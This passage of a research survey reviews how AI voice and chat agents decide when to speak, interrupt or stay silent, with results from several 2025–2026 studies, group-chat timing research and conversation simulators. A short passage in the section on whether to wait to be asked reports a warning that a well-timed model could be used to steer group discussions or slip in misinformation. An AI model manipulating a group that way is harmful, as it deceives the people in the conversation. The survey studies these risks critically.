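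Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested four commercial systems, though not GPT-Live. In 400 trials per system, a simulated user either needed help, such as when struggling to choose between travel recommendations, or described a danger at home or while driving. To succeed, the system had to interrupt at least a second before the user finished. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 8.8% of trials, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime in 2.2%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 1.8% and Grok Voice in none. Only ten of these 51 interruptions gave the help or warning the user needed.

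Moshi interrupted far more often, in 67.5% of trials, but none of its interruptions helped. It typically started about four seconds before the point where the researchers judged an interruption was needed. A count of interruptions alone would have made it look like the most attentive system.

Commercial models may interrupt rarely partly because of how companies set up their services. Dong and colleagues note that a provider's own turn detection may control when a model starts to respond, and a detector that waits for the user to stop speaking would prevent interruptions even if the model had recognised a reason to interrupt.

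### Instructions and style settings

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* that a proactive reply can feel supportive to one user and intrusive to another. No single threshold for speaking will suit everyone, so developers need a way to adjust the threshold.

The simplest way to control when an agent speaks would be to tell it in words. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tests whether full-duplex models follow such instructions. One instruction is to give brief acknowledgments while the user talks, and another is to stay completely silent, without even a backchannel, until the user has clearly finished. The test runs the same conversation under different instructions to distinguish instruction-following from a model's default behavior. Peng and colleagues describe compliance in this test as low, and their own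 instructions to interrupt also had little effect.

Developers often give an agent only a role and expect it to infer suitable behaviour. An agent told to act as a debate coach, for instance, should handle silence differently from one told to act as a meditation guide, without a rule for each case. *DuplexSpeechBench-IFEval* (Mathur and Manocha, 2026) measures whether voice agents can infer from a role when to speak, using 1,038 test cases built from 240 controlled conversations.

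Pan and colleagues instead trained a separate controller for timing and left the words to an existing speech model. At each step, the controller chooses one of five actions:

- do nothing;
- take the turn after the user finishes;
- take the turn before the user finishes;
- give a backchannel;
- stop talking because the user has broken in.

They trained the controller on almost 3,000 hours of conversation, nearly all of it real telephone and face-to-face talk. They sorted the recordings by how one of the two people behaved, from "patient" (no early starts) to "assertive" (only early starts), and paired each recording with a matching instruction. Switching the instruction from patient to assertive cut the controller's wait after a user's turn from 1,520 to 490 ms. Under the assertive instruction, its early starts came about 630 ms before the user finished. It followed the two extreme styles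 at least 95% of the time, but one of the mixed styles only 62% of the time.

*RESPOND*, a framework from Microsoft Research, gives designers two similar settings, one for how often the agent backchannels and one for how readily it claims a turn.

These settings control only how early and how often an agent speaks. A listener who starts 630 ms early has often simply predicted the end of the turn. Pan and colleagues labelled their recordings by who started when, so the labels don't distinguish a necessary correction from eager agreement. An assertive setting may therefore produce more of both. To decide when to interrupt a false claim, an agent also needs an estimate of *p* that depends on what the user said.

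### Silence tokens

A text model can hold back by producing a silence token, a symbol for "no reply" that the application hides. The token does for text roughly what padding tokens do for Moshi's speech. In a group discussion, or a written group chat such as ChatGPT's, it could work like this:

1. After each message, the application gives the model the recent conversation.
2. The model produces ">" to stay silent or "<" to speak.
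3. After ">", the application shows nothing and waits for the next message. After "<", it has a model write the contribution.

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) used these two tokens in *When2Speak* to train models for group discussions. They credit the silence token to DiscussLLM (Patel and colleagues, 2025), a system trained on generated conversations in which an AI participant stayed silent until it could correct a fact, define a concept, supply data, identify a source or draw several views together.

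Nama and colleagues kept those five kinds of contribution and varied the tone and style of the conversations. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn each of 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers into a discussion among two to six people and an AI agent. The discussions contained about 217,000 points at which the agent either spoke or stayed silent. It spoke at about 14% of them, and in 86% of those cases nobody had addressed it by name.

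They measured two kinds of error. The missed intervention rate is the share of warranted contributions that the model failed to make. The false interruption rate is the share of moments calling for silence when the model spoke. The table gives both rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and converts them into counts per 100 decisions, of which about 14 call for a contribution.

| Version of the model | Missed intervention rate | False interruption rate | Warranted contributions made, per 100 decisions | Missed, per 100 | Unwanted, per 100 |
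|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.8% | 73.1% | 11.9 | 1.8 | 63.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.4% | 6.6 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 18.6% | 22.7% | 11.2 | 2.5 | 19.6 |

The model spoke far too often when it was only given a prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) nearly stopped the unwanted contributions, but the model then missed about half of the warranted ones. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, still missed 49% after the same training. Reinforcement learning reduced the smaller model's miss rate to 19–22%, depending on the settings.

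Nama and colleagues present the reinforcement learning result as an improvement, but that depends on how much worse a miss is than an unwanted contribution. Per 100 decisions, reinforcement learning avoided 4.6 misses and added 15.8 unwanted contributions, so it helps only if a miss is more than 3.4 times as bad as an unwanted contribution. Even for the safety warning above, where *m* is three times *c*, the fine-tuned model would do slightly better. After reinforcement learning, only about a third of the model's contributions would be wanted.

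The reinforcement learning reward included an extra penalty for false interruptions, so something else must have made the model speak more. One likely cause is that half of each training batch called for speech, compared with about one in seven examples in the dataset. Without this balancing, the model learned never to speak. The reward also gave partial credit for speaking slightly too early.

Separating the decision to speak from writing the contribution seems to help models speak when they should. When Nama and colleagues trained models to produce either a silence token or the full contribution, the models missed 74% to 79% of the warranted contributions. The same models missed about half when they only had to choose between one symbol for speaking and another for silence.

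All the conversations are synthetic. A contribution counts as warranted wherever GPT-4 Turbo placed one, and it was told to place one to three per discussion. The error rates therefore measure how closely a model reproduces GPT-4 Turbo's choices, not whether people in a real discussion would have wanted the agent to speak. The trained models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the prompt-only results may no longer be typical.

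### Learning from who spoke next

Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, instead used existing transcripts of design meetings and companies' earnings calls with investors, along with scripts of the television series *Friends*. After each utterance, they picked a participant other than the speaker and checked whether that person spoke next. This produced 120,160 decisions.

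The table shows how often people and models gave the right answer on the *Friends* scripts. Balanced accuracy, the measure used for TurnGPT, here averages the scores for speaking and for staying silent.

| Situation | Right answer | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone addresses the person directly | Speak | 83% | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Nobody mentions the person, but the context calls for a response | Speak | 79% | 85% | 81% | 63% |
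| The others are talking among themselves | Stay silent | 78% | 60% | 87% | 87% |
| The others mention the person without addressing them | Stay silent | 28% | 19% | 34% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 64% | 55% | 61% | 73% |

Most of the eight models that Bhagtani and colleagues tested spoke too readily when prompted without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by up to 23 percentage points on the meetings and 27 on the earnings calls, mostly because the models stayed silent more often. Training a model to also give a one-sentence reason before each decision raised its accuracy on the *Friends* scripts from 64% to 71%, but raised its balanced accuracy by only two points.

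The fine-tuned model outscored the three people who did the task, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. The scripts record who spoke next, not whether anyone wanted that person to speak. When somebody mentions Ross, he could well respond, but that answer counts as wrong if the writers gave the next line to Monica. The three people agreed with each other only moderately. A model trained on the show can also learn its writers' habits. The overall scores are not quite comparable, because the people judged a smaller sample with a lower share of the hardest cases.

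Data from real conversation has the same labeling problem, because listeners who didn't speak first may have had something equally good to say. A system trained on this data learns that they all should have stayed silent.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes that methods for predicting the next speaker have had limited success and usually treat the agent as purely reactive. Its framework instead models the agent's own motivation to speak. This is closer to self-selection, since people often join a conversation because they have something to say. However, the agent then has to judge the value of its own contribution, which is difficult for a model that can't recognise a false claim or a danger.

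### Whether to wait to be asked

The main argument for proactive agents is that people can't ask for help with a problem they haven't noticed. Peng and colleagues give the example of a student who makes an early mistake while explaining their reasoning to a tutor. If the tutor waits for a question, the mistake may affect the rest of the explanation. A warning is also useless once the accident has happened. An agent that speaks only when someone names it would miss most of the contributions in the *When2Speak* group discussions.

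One argument for waiting is that human listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, as Kendrick found. Another is that a user who wants more from a quiet agent can usually ask for it, whereas an interruption has already disrupted the conversation by the time the user objects. In a group, it disrupts the conversation for everyone.

There is also a risk of manipulation. Nama and colleagues warn that someone could use a model with good timing to steer a group discussion, make persuasive messages more effective or slip in misinformation. An agent that speaks only when asked would give that person fewer chances to do this.

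For the systems tested so far, waiting is the better default. The voice models rarely interrupted for a good reason, and the text models that spoke up more often also made many more unwanted contributions. This conclusion depends on their error rates, so it could change if GPT-Live or a later model is much better at recognising when a contribution is needed.

Exceptions make most sense where failing to speak could have serious consequences or the user has asked for interruptions. Someone learning a language might want an agent to correct every verb error, but only at the end of a sentence. A kitchen assistant could wait to be asked about recipes but speak at once if its user is about to mix bleach with an acid. Moshi and PersonaPlex seldom gave a warning even when they had the floor, so a developer using models like these would need a separate check for such dangers. That check would need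 to raise few enough false alarms that users don't switch it off.

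## Timing messages in text chat and group chat

People in a text chat can all write at the same time, whereas speaking out of turn makes it harder for others to be heard. Most chat systems show a message to others only after its writer sends it, and place it below the messages that reached the server earlier. Readers therefore can't respond with "mm-hm" halfway through a message or predict its end from the first few words.

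Markman (2005) points out in *To Send or Not to Send* that a speaker gets the floor and then builds a turn, while a chat writer builds the turn first and claims the floor only when the message appears on everyone's screen.

### How threads become interleaved

Garcia and Jacobs called this kind of chat quasi-synchronous because everyone is present but nobody sees the others writing. They video-recorded people's screens, which showed what each person typed as well as what they sent. *Text Chat In Action* (O'Neill and Martin, 2003) reports that Garcia and Jacobs found a writer can select somebody to reply but can't make that reply come next. Other messages may appear first, and people don't treat the delay as a missing answer, though they would in speech. Two unrelated messages can also land next to each other and look like a question and its answer, which Garcia and Jacobs called a phantom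 adjacency pair.

This invented group chat about the weekend at the cottage contains two such pairs. The times are in seconds from the first message.

| Line | Time | Writer | Message | Thread | Follows on from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ana | What time are we leaving on Friday? | Travel | |
| 2 | 4 | Cleo | Has anyone bought firewood? | Firewood | |
| 3 | 11 | Ben | After five | Travel | Line 1 |
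| 4 | 15 | Dev | No | Firewood | Line 2 |
| 5 | 21 | Ana | Dev, can you still drive? | Travel | Line 3 |
| 6 | 24 | Dev | I can do it tomorrow | Firewood | Line 4 |
| 7 | 31 | Cleo | Thanks! | Firewood | Line 6 |
| 8 | 35 | Dev | Ana, yes | Travel | Line 5 |

The messages form two threads. In lines 1, 3, 5 and 8, the friends agree to leave after five with Dev driving. In lines 2, 4, 6 and 7, Dev says that nobody has bought firewood and offers to get some. If the messages are read as a single thread, Dev seems to reject Ben's departure time in line 4 and to offer to drive on the wrong day in line 6.

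The timing helps separate them. Line 6 appeared three seconds after line 5, which is hardly long enough to read Ana's question and type five words, so Dev had probably started writing before line 5 arrived. A chat model that receives only names and words doesn't have this clue.

Garcia and Jacobs found that people reply quickly, keep messages short and split long ones so that an answer is more likely to appear near its question. People also name the person they are answering, as Dev does in line 8, or repeat some of that person's words.

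Interleaving can be heavy in a busy chat. *Relevance in computer-mediated conversation* (Herring, 2013) reproduces an exchange from Internet Relay Chat, an early group chat system, in which none of seven successive messages responds to the one before it. In an extract from a busier channel, automatic notices about people joining and leaving take up 11 of 18 lines.

Researchers disagree about how much this confuses people. An earlier survey, Herring's *Interactional coherence in CMC* (1999), found that related messages were often separated and that topics drifted quickly. Some students in a class that Herring later analysed called their chat "chaos", though several of them had joined in the jokes by the end. O'Neill and Martin found little confusion in online business seminars where 6 to 11 people used the chat, and participants even joked about the misreadings that interleaving made possible.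 Part of the explanation is that the text stays on the screen, so readers can reread it. The purpose of the chat probably matters too.

Herring (1999), in *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat*, compared 1,540 messages from an online pharmacology class with 338 from a social channel. More than three quarters of the class messages stayed strictly on topic, versus half of the social ones. The class was more orderly because its teachers asked most of the questions and kept returning to the lesson plan, but they also did most of the "talking". Similarly, the messages an AI facilitator posts to keep a group on track take up space that people could have used.

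### How long people take to reply

In speech, the usual gap between turns is a fifth of a second. For writing, *Pauses and Response Latencies* (Kalman, Ravid and colleagues, 2006) measured more than 170,000 reply times in three collections: emails by employees of the energy company Enron, posts in university course forums, and answers on Google Answers, where users paid for replies to their questions.

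| Collection | Replies | Average reply time | Sent within the average time | Sent within ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 15,815 | 28.8 hours | 86% | 97% |
| University forums | 115,416 | 23.5 hours | 80% | 99% |
| Google Answers | 40,072 | 1.6 hours | 84% | 97% |

The averages differ widely, but the distributions have nearly the same shape. In each, the number of replies that took time *t* is roughly proportional to *t* raised to a power between −1.7 and −2. With a power of −2, replies after ten days are about a hundredth as common as replies after one day. A few very late replies raise the average, so most replies come much sooner than that.

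Kalman and colleagues suggest several reasons for this pattern. People with too many messages may answer immediately or not at all, and a quick reply is one of the few ways to show care in writing. Login times may also produce the pattern. Some of the slowest "replies" didn't answer the original message. One Enron employee seems to have used a 109-day-old email to avoid looking up somebody's address.

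Kalman and colleagues also restated the 1974 turn-taking rules for this kind of exchange. If the sender selects someone, that person should reply as soon as practicable, but the other recipients may reply too. If the sender selects nobody, any recipient may reply, and the sender may add another message. Recipients keep the right to reply after someone else has replied, so several people may answer the same question.

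Their practical proposal is to treat a lack of response as silence after ten times the average reply time. For the Enron emails, that is about 12 days. They state with better than 95% confidence that no reply will come after that point. But they measured only messages that eventually got a reply, and the confidence depends on how many messages never do. If a share *r* of messages is eventually answered, and 3% of those answers arrive after the cut-off, then

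P(an answer is still to come) = 0.03*r* / (1 − 0.97*r*)

At *r* = 0.5 this is about 3%, as they suggest. At *r* = 0.9 it is about 21%, so an agent that gave up on a reliable colleague after 12 days would be wrong about one time in five. The collections also date from 1998 to 2004 and none comes from a messaging app, so an agent that sends reminders would need reply times from its own setting.

People draw conclusions from these delays, much as they do from a pause of 700 ms in speech. Kalman and Rafaeli, in *Online Pauses and Silence*, asked 55 business students in Israel to imagine that they had interviewed a salesperson for a job and emailed a follow-up question. The candidate replied after a day, replied after two weeks, or had not replied after a month. Silence lowered the students' ratings on most measures if the candidate had impressed them in the interview, but on only three of the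 eight if not. A two-week delay made no significant difference to the ratings of the less impressive candidate. Among participants with a definite opinion, 57% would recommend a candidate who replied in a day, but only 19% one who had not replied after a month.

The participants imagined a person, and few of them saw each version, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an agent. Agents can also reply too quickly, since they can post a paragraph within seconds. Kalman and Rafaeli list the effect of unexpectedly fast replies as an open question.

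### What an agent has to decide

In a written group chat, an agent has to make five decisions:

1. **When to check the chat.** It can check after every message or at regular intervals. An agent that runs only when a message arrives cannot notice that a question has gone unanswered while everyone is quiet.
2. **Whether to post.** The cost rule for speaking applies here too. A needless message does less harm than a spoken interruption because nobody has to stop writing, but it stays on the screen and pushes questions further from their answers.
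3. **What to answer.** With several threads open, the agent has to choose one and make the choice clear, for instance by naming a person.
4. **How long to wait.** A fast answer can be useful, but it may also come before people have had time to answer each other.
5. **What to do if the chat moves on.** The agent can post its message anyway, revise it or discard it.

Suppose an agent in the cottage chat starts writing a ten-word answer to Ana's first question at second 2, at one word per second. It will be ready to post at second 12, one second after Ben has answered. If it checks the chat again before posting, it can drop the message.

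Markman's recordings show how one person handled such moments. Six students were discussing whether to use PowerPoint or Word for an assignment, and Markman followed the one who posted most. The student had just typed "everyone" when another message appeared, then stopped to read it, deleted a few letters, typed them again and sent "everyone needs to contribute, please". Another time, the student abandoned a half-typed opinion and asked "why?" after two others had simply agreed.

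Such changes were rare. Markman notes that someone who kept revising a message in response to new ones might never post at all. An agent could have the same problem in a busy chat, so it would need a limit on how often it restarts a message.

### An agent in the game of Mafia

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent that makes most of these decisions separately and tested it in games with people. It uses the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two roles. A scheduler decides when to post, and a generator writes the message:

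1. The scheduler receives the chat with the time of each message and the current time. It produces one code word to wait or another to send.
2. If it chooses to wait, the process starts again with the latest messages.
3. If it chooses to send, the generator writes one short, informal message.
4. The agent holds the message for one second per word, to imitate typing, and then posts it.

The scheduler's prompt depends on how the agent's share of the messages compares with a target of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of active players. In a game with eight players, an agent that has written 3 of 40 messages (7.5%) is below its target of 12.5%, so the prompt encourages it to write more. If it has written 7 of 40 (17.5%), the prompt tells it to let others take a turn. When only four players remain, the target rises to 25%.

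In Mafia, each player is secretly either a member of the mafia or a bystander, and only the mafia know who is who. Everyone discusses whom to suspect and votes one player out during the day, and the mafia choose a bystander to eliminate at night. Timing matters because a player who says too much or too little may look suspicious. In these games, the player who had written the most messages was the most likely to be voted out, although this doesn't show that writing more caused the votes.

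Sixty-four people played 21 games, with 7 to 12 players in each, including one agent. They knew that one player was an AI but not which. The agent sent 211 of the 2,558 messages.

| Measure | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per daytime phase | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Words per message | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Different words used in a game | 32 | 67 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Eckhaus and colleagues measured the time since anyone else's last message and the time between a player's own messages. On both measures, the agent's averages were distributed much like people's, with slightly less variation.

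These results show that a simple design can give an agent a human rhythm, but they are weaker evidence that the model recognised good moments to post. The prompt pushed it towards an equal share of the messages, which partly explains the similar message count. The timing figures are averages over a whole game, which an agent could match while posting at the wrong moments. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing the scheduler with an agent simply prompted to speak after every *n* messages.

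Messages that arrived while the agent was composing also had no effect on what it posted. The games lasted about 15 minutes and averaged 122 messages, or roughly one every seven seconds. At a second per word, the agent's typical message took about eleven seconds, so someone else would usually have posted before it appeared.

The agent's messages were easier to tell from people's by their content than by their timing. They were about two and a half times as long, despite instructions to keep them short. A classifier using numerical representations of the messages' meaning distinguished the agent's messages from people's with an F1 score of 0.98. When players were asked after each game to identify the agent, 59.6% of their answers were correct. Eckhaus and colleagues stress that more than 40% were wrong, but a random guess among the other players would have been right only about 15% of the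 time. Once players knew which one was the agent, they rated its timing at 3.2 out of 5 and its similarity to a human at 2.6.

The medium may partly explain even the wrong guesses. Herring describes a 1990s chat program called Julia that matched keywords and often changed the subject, yet convinced one man for several weeks that it was a woman. Herring argues that people in social chats send so many loosely related messages themselves that a program's stray remarks don't stand out.

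### A facilitator for three people

An agent can be useful in a group without passing as a person. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested an openly artificial facilitator in three-person text chats. Each group discussed a policy question, negotiated over a pool of money and tried to agree on a charity. After each participant's message, the facilitator chose whether to speak.

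In the first study, 144 groups held 432 conversations with a facilitator that followed prompts the researchers had written for each task. The system then used these conversations to learn one set of rules for all three tasks:

1. A language model read the transcripts, the participants' feedback and the results, and drew lessons from them.
2. Another model turned the lessons into changes to a written list of rules, which started out empty.
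3. A third model compared what the facilitator would do under the new and previous rules, without knowing which was which.
4. Its reasons fed into the next round of changes, and the system removed rules that proved harmful or went unused.

The final list had 53 rules, many of which were more specific versions of vague advice about not disrupting the group. The facilitator was to stay silent during rapid exchanges, hold back after one participant had asked another a question, and wait longer after a controversial claim. When it spoke, it was to favor asking one person a single question. For 736 moments from held-out conversations, the judging model rated the new facilitator's choice better 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

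The researchers then tried the new rules with 154 other groups, in 462 conversations. The table compares the two studies.

| | Written prompts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 203 | 144 |
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
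| Groups that agreed on a valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |

The facilitator spoke about a quarter less often, and participants reported less friction. This is some of the best evidence that a quieter agent can suit a group, because it comes from the people in the conversations, whereas When2Speak relies on a language model's choices.

The cause is less certain. Liu and colleagues did not assign groups to the two versions at random, and people in the second study expected less of AI facilitators from the start. The rules also changed what the facilitator said, so silence alone may not explain the lower friction. The improvement in comfort was barely significant.

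Both agreement rates in the table were lower with the learned rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rules preserved the groups' results, since none of the differences was statistically significant, but a fall of nearly eight percentage points in valid divisions would matter if it were real. A facilitator that hardly speaks might avoid annoying people but also fail to help them finish. The judging model could not detect this harm because it assessed each decision separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewarded restraint at each moment without accounting for the effect of a long silence.

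### Making the typing visible

Both of those agents work in chats where each message appears all at once. If people can see each other type, some of the overlap found in speech becomes possible. *Turn-Taking and the Local Management of Conversation* studied three people using a chat that transmitted every keystroke and found that they typed over each other in bursts and then left long pauses.

Kim, Chang and Bak (2025), in *Text Overlap*, first watched seven pairs of people use a chat of this kind. The participants typed brief acknowledgments such as "yeah" while their partner was still writing, and sometimes answered a question before their partner had finished typing it. They deleted their own message if their partner's made it unnecessary.

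The researchers then trained a chatbot, OverlapBot, to do the same. As the user types, the model decides whether to wait or to overlap with a backchannel or an answer. After "Have you painted", for example, it might type "Mm-hmm", then answer only once the user has added "anything recently?" The training examples came partly from Switchboard calls and partly from written instructions and answers, which the researchers cut at random points to imitate early replies. Fixed rules handle deletions, because a language model only adds text.

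On test examples, OverlapBot had an F1 score of 0.65 for predicting when to overlap, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without special training. For choosing between a backchannel and an answer, OverlapBot scored 0.80 and GPT-4o scored 0.73. These scores measure how well each model matched the constructed examples, so they don't show whether a user would have welcomed the overlap.

Eighteen people then chatted with both OverlapBot and a conventional chatbot. They sent 72% more messages when talking to OverlapBot, and OverlapBot sent 130% more than the conventional chatbot. Conversations with OverlapBot also lasted longer, so the increases per minute were smaller, at 51% and 98%. Messages on both sides were shorter, and the user and OverlapBot typed at the same time for 6% of the conversation. Participants found OverlapBot more like a person and more efficient, though some thought its answers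 were less well structured.

More messages don't necessarily mean a better conversation, particularly when some are only "uh-huh". The conventional chatbot also used the original Llama model and hid the typing on both sides, so the comparison can't separate the effect of overlap from the effects of visible typing or extra training. Visible typing also has a drawback for users, because the chatbot receives words they might have deleted before sending.

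### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, it announced that it would extend them to logged-in users worldwide. Up to twenty people could join a chat through a link. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the company had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Users could mention "ChatGPT" when they wanted a reply.

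ChatGPT could also react to a message with an emoji, which serves some of the functions of a backchannel without adding a message. Only ChatGPT's responses counted towards usage limits, and each one counted against the person it was responding to. The service therefore had to link every response to one person, even when several people might have wanted it.

Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* raised the worry that a bot in a group would interrupt or help too much, and noted that most users so far preferred to talk to AI alone. It also described a rival, Continua, whose bot joined people's existing group chats, whereas ChatGPT required friends to move their conversation into OpenAI's app.

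OpenAI began retiring ChatGPT's group chats on 9 July 2026. Since then, nobody has been able to create or join a new one. Existing chats became read-only in the UK, while members elsewhere could keep writing for as long as OpenAI left messaging on. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* describes the feature as a pilot and says the company is ending it to simplify the product, but still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

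That explanation doesn't mention ChatGPT's timing. A company can drop a feature that works because few people use it or because it complicates the app. OpenAI's two announcements also include no figures for how often ChatGPT spoke needlessly or stayed silent when the group wanted it to speak, so neither the launch nor the closure is evidence of how well it had learned when to stay quiet.

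## Simulating conversation between people

A language model can write every part in a conversation. Social scientists use such simulations to study how opinions spread and how groups make decisions. Game developers use them to make characters talk, and engineers use them to produce training dialogues, such as the group discussions in *When2Speak* and the spoken dialogues in *DUPLEXGEN*. Because no people are present to take turns, the builder of the simulation has to decide how the next speaker is chosen.

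### Five ways to allocate turns

| Method | What settles who speaks next | What it can produce | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole script | One model, as it writes each line | Any order of speakers, unequal shares, written murmurs and broken-off sentences | Real timing, and participants who decide separately |
| Fixed rotation | A list | Complete turns that respond to earlier ones | Choosing the next speaker, self-selection, silence, carrying on, interruption |
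| Controller | A program or model that picks a speaker | Selection by name, unequal shares | Self-selection, and usually overlap |
| Bidding | The agent with the best bid | Self-selection, silence, dominance, withdrawal | Overlap and interruption, if agents bid only between utterances |
| Shared clock | Whoever starts | Gaps, overlap, simultaneous starts, interruption | Anything faster than the agents can decide |

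The simplest way to simulate a conversation is to have one model write the whole script, which can look much like a transcript. But because the same model writes one speaker's question and the other's answer, the second speaker can't misjudge where the question will end. The model also sets where an interruption cuts off a sentence, so the speakers never compete for the floor.

Making simulated speakers take turns in a fixed order can produce a detectable pattern in their messages. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, used eight models to simulate chats and measured how similar each message was to the others. Agents tended to resemble their own earlier messages, so similarity rose at intervals equal to the number of participants. People who decide who speaks next as they go have no reason to produce this pattern. The simulated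 chats were also more positive and repetitive than written chats between people, and early topics dominated them for longer, though this may be due more to how developers train the models than to the order of speakers.

A controller can follow rules closer to those of human talk. Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, based their agents for murder-mystery games on the 1974 rules. The controller can also be the model that writes the messages. Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, had four small models write debates with four to six participants. Each model wrote debates either all at once or turn by turn, choosing a speaker and an addressee before writing each message. The best model, Qwen2.5, met all the requirements, including that every participant write something, in 78%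 of the turn-by-turn debates and 20% of those written all at once. The turn-by-turn method took four to eight times as long.

### Bidding for the floor

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, simulated a town hall meeting about compulsory solar panels, with six characters who competed to speak:

1. After each utterance, a model updates every character's private notes. These include how far the discussion conflicts with the character's views, how risky it would be to speak, whether the character wants to, and how many seconds the character needs to think.
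2. Among the characters who want to speak, the program picks the one with the shortest thinking time.
3. That character speaks without interruption, and the others receive the new utterance.

If no character wants to speak, the researchers can either allow a silence or force a randomly chosen character to talk.

This comes close to rule 2 of the 1974 model, which gives the turn to whoever starts first. However, the thinking time is only a number the language model generates, so a character may get the turn because the language model generates short times for that type of person.

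Characters were more likely to want to speak when the discussion conflicted with their views, and less likely when speaking seemed risky. Once a character wanted to speak, the rule for allocating turns affected whether it got the floor far more than its private notes did. The odds of getting the floor were 3.3 times as high with bidding as with fixed rotation. The study doesn't show that people behave this way, because the same model generated both the private notes and the wish to speak, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the simulated meeting with a real one.

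### Running agents on a shared clock

*From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people in a clothes shop and a group discussion. The simulated people share a clock, as the Mafia agent in the previous section did with human players. Every action takes time, and different agents' actions can overlap. For example, speech takes ten seconds per 150 characters, so one agent can start talking while another is mid-sentence. This allows unscripted interruptions and late replies.

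An agent reasons again when its current action ends, and a period of silent listening can last ten seconds. At the simulation's speaking rate, an agent says only three characters in 200 ms, the usual gap between human turns. To reproduce such gaps, agents would have to reconsider their actions several times a second, as full-duplex models do, which would take far more computation than deciding once per utterance.

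### How FORMS ranks the candidates

FORMS, a system that Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Opinion*, published in September 2026, stages spoken debates between three characters and a human moderator. Sam is a cautious legislator, Alex is an optimist from industry, and Taylor is a social advocate. After each utterance, a small model estimates how strongly it calls for a response from each character's profile. The controller then calculates

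score = estimated relevance to the profile + *ω* × (1 if the utterance addresses the character by name, otherwise 0)

The bonus *ω* is large enough that being named outweighs any difference in relevance. Whoever has the highest score speaks next, but the previous speaker can't speak again unless the utterance names them.

Suppose Sam says that no company should release a model without a licence, and the relevance scores are 0.8 for Sam, 0.7 for Alex and 0.4 for Taylor. Sam scores highest but has just spoken, so Alex replies. If the moderator then asks "Taylor, do you agree?" and *ω* is 1, Taylor's score rises by 1, which puts Taylor ahead of the others.

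Transcripts of human talk don't show one person taking two turns in a row either, because researchers count continued talk as one turn. When nobody responded to Ana's "We could ask for seven", she added "Or there's the Thai place". A FORMS agent cannot continue like this, because the ban requires another agent to speak after each of its utterances. The agents also cannot all stay silent, since one of the eligible agents always has the highest score.

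The formula bans only the most recent speaker from speaking next. When the moderator stays out, this limits each agent to about half of the utterances, which makes participation look more equal but doesn't ensure that everyone speaks. If Sam's and Alex's remarks always suit each other better than they suit Taylor, Sam and Alex can alternate indefinitely, even though Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues introduced the ban to prevent such loops.

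FORMS also imitates the start of a human turn. The ranking takes about 18 ms, but the version with the more expressive voice needs about a second to begin a reply. During that second, it plays a short sound, such as a sigh or a laugh. Only the moderator can interrupt.

The researchers measured these delays and audience reactions, but not how closely the debates resembled human turn-taking. In a pilot group of 25 adults, 91% of those who answered found the debate more truthful than similar debates between people, though they had not watched a human debate for comparison. An audience can also find a debate convincing even if people would never take turns that way.

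### Comparing simulated and real telephone calls

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, compared 200 Switchboard calls with six sets of about 200 simulated calls each. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each wrote two sets turn by turn, with a different prompt for each set. Two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, failed to work turn by turn, so each wrote one set by producing whole calls at once. The prompts matched the simulated calls to the real ones by topic and by the callers' age, gender and education.

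The table covers the main part of the calls. The similarity scores compare neighbouring turns. The first number is for an earlier stretch and the second is for a later one.

| | People | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Vicuna | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 14 | 53–56 | 78–84 | 17 | 19 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.78–0.80, 0.81–0.83 | 0.83–0.84, 0.85–0.86 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.61 |
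| Similarity in grammar | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.28–0.30, 0.33–0.35 | 0.34–0.36, 0.37–0.40 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.17 |
| "Oh" per 100 words | 0.57 | 0.16–1.19 | 0.07–0.68 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| "Okay" per 100 words | 0.16 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| "Uh-huh" per 100 words | 1.03 | 0.00–0.12 | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

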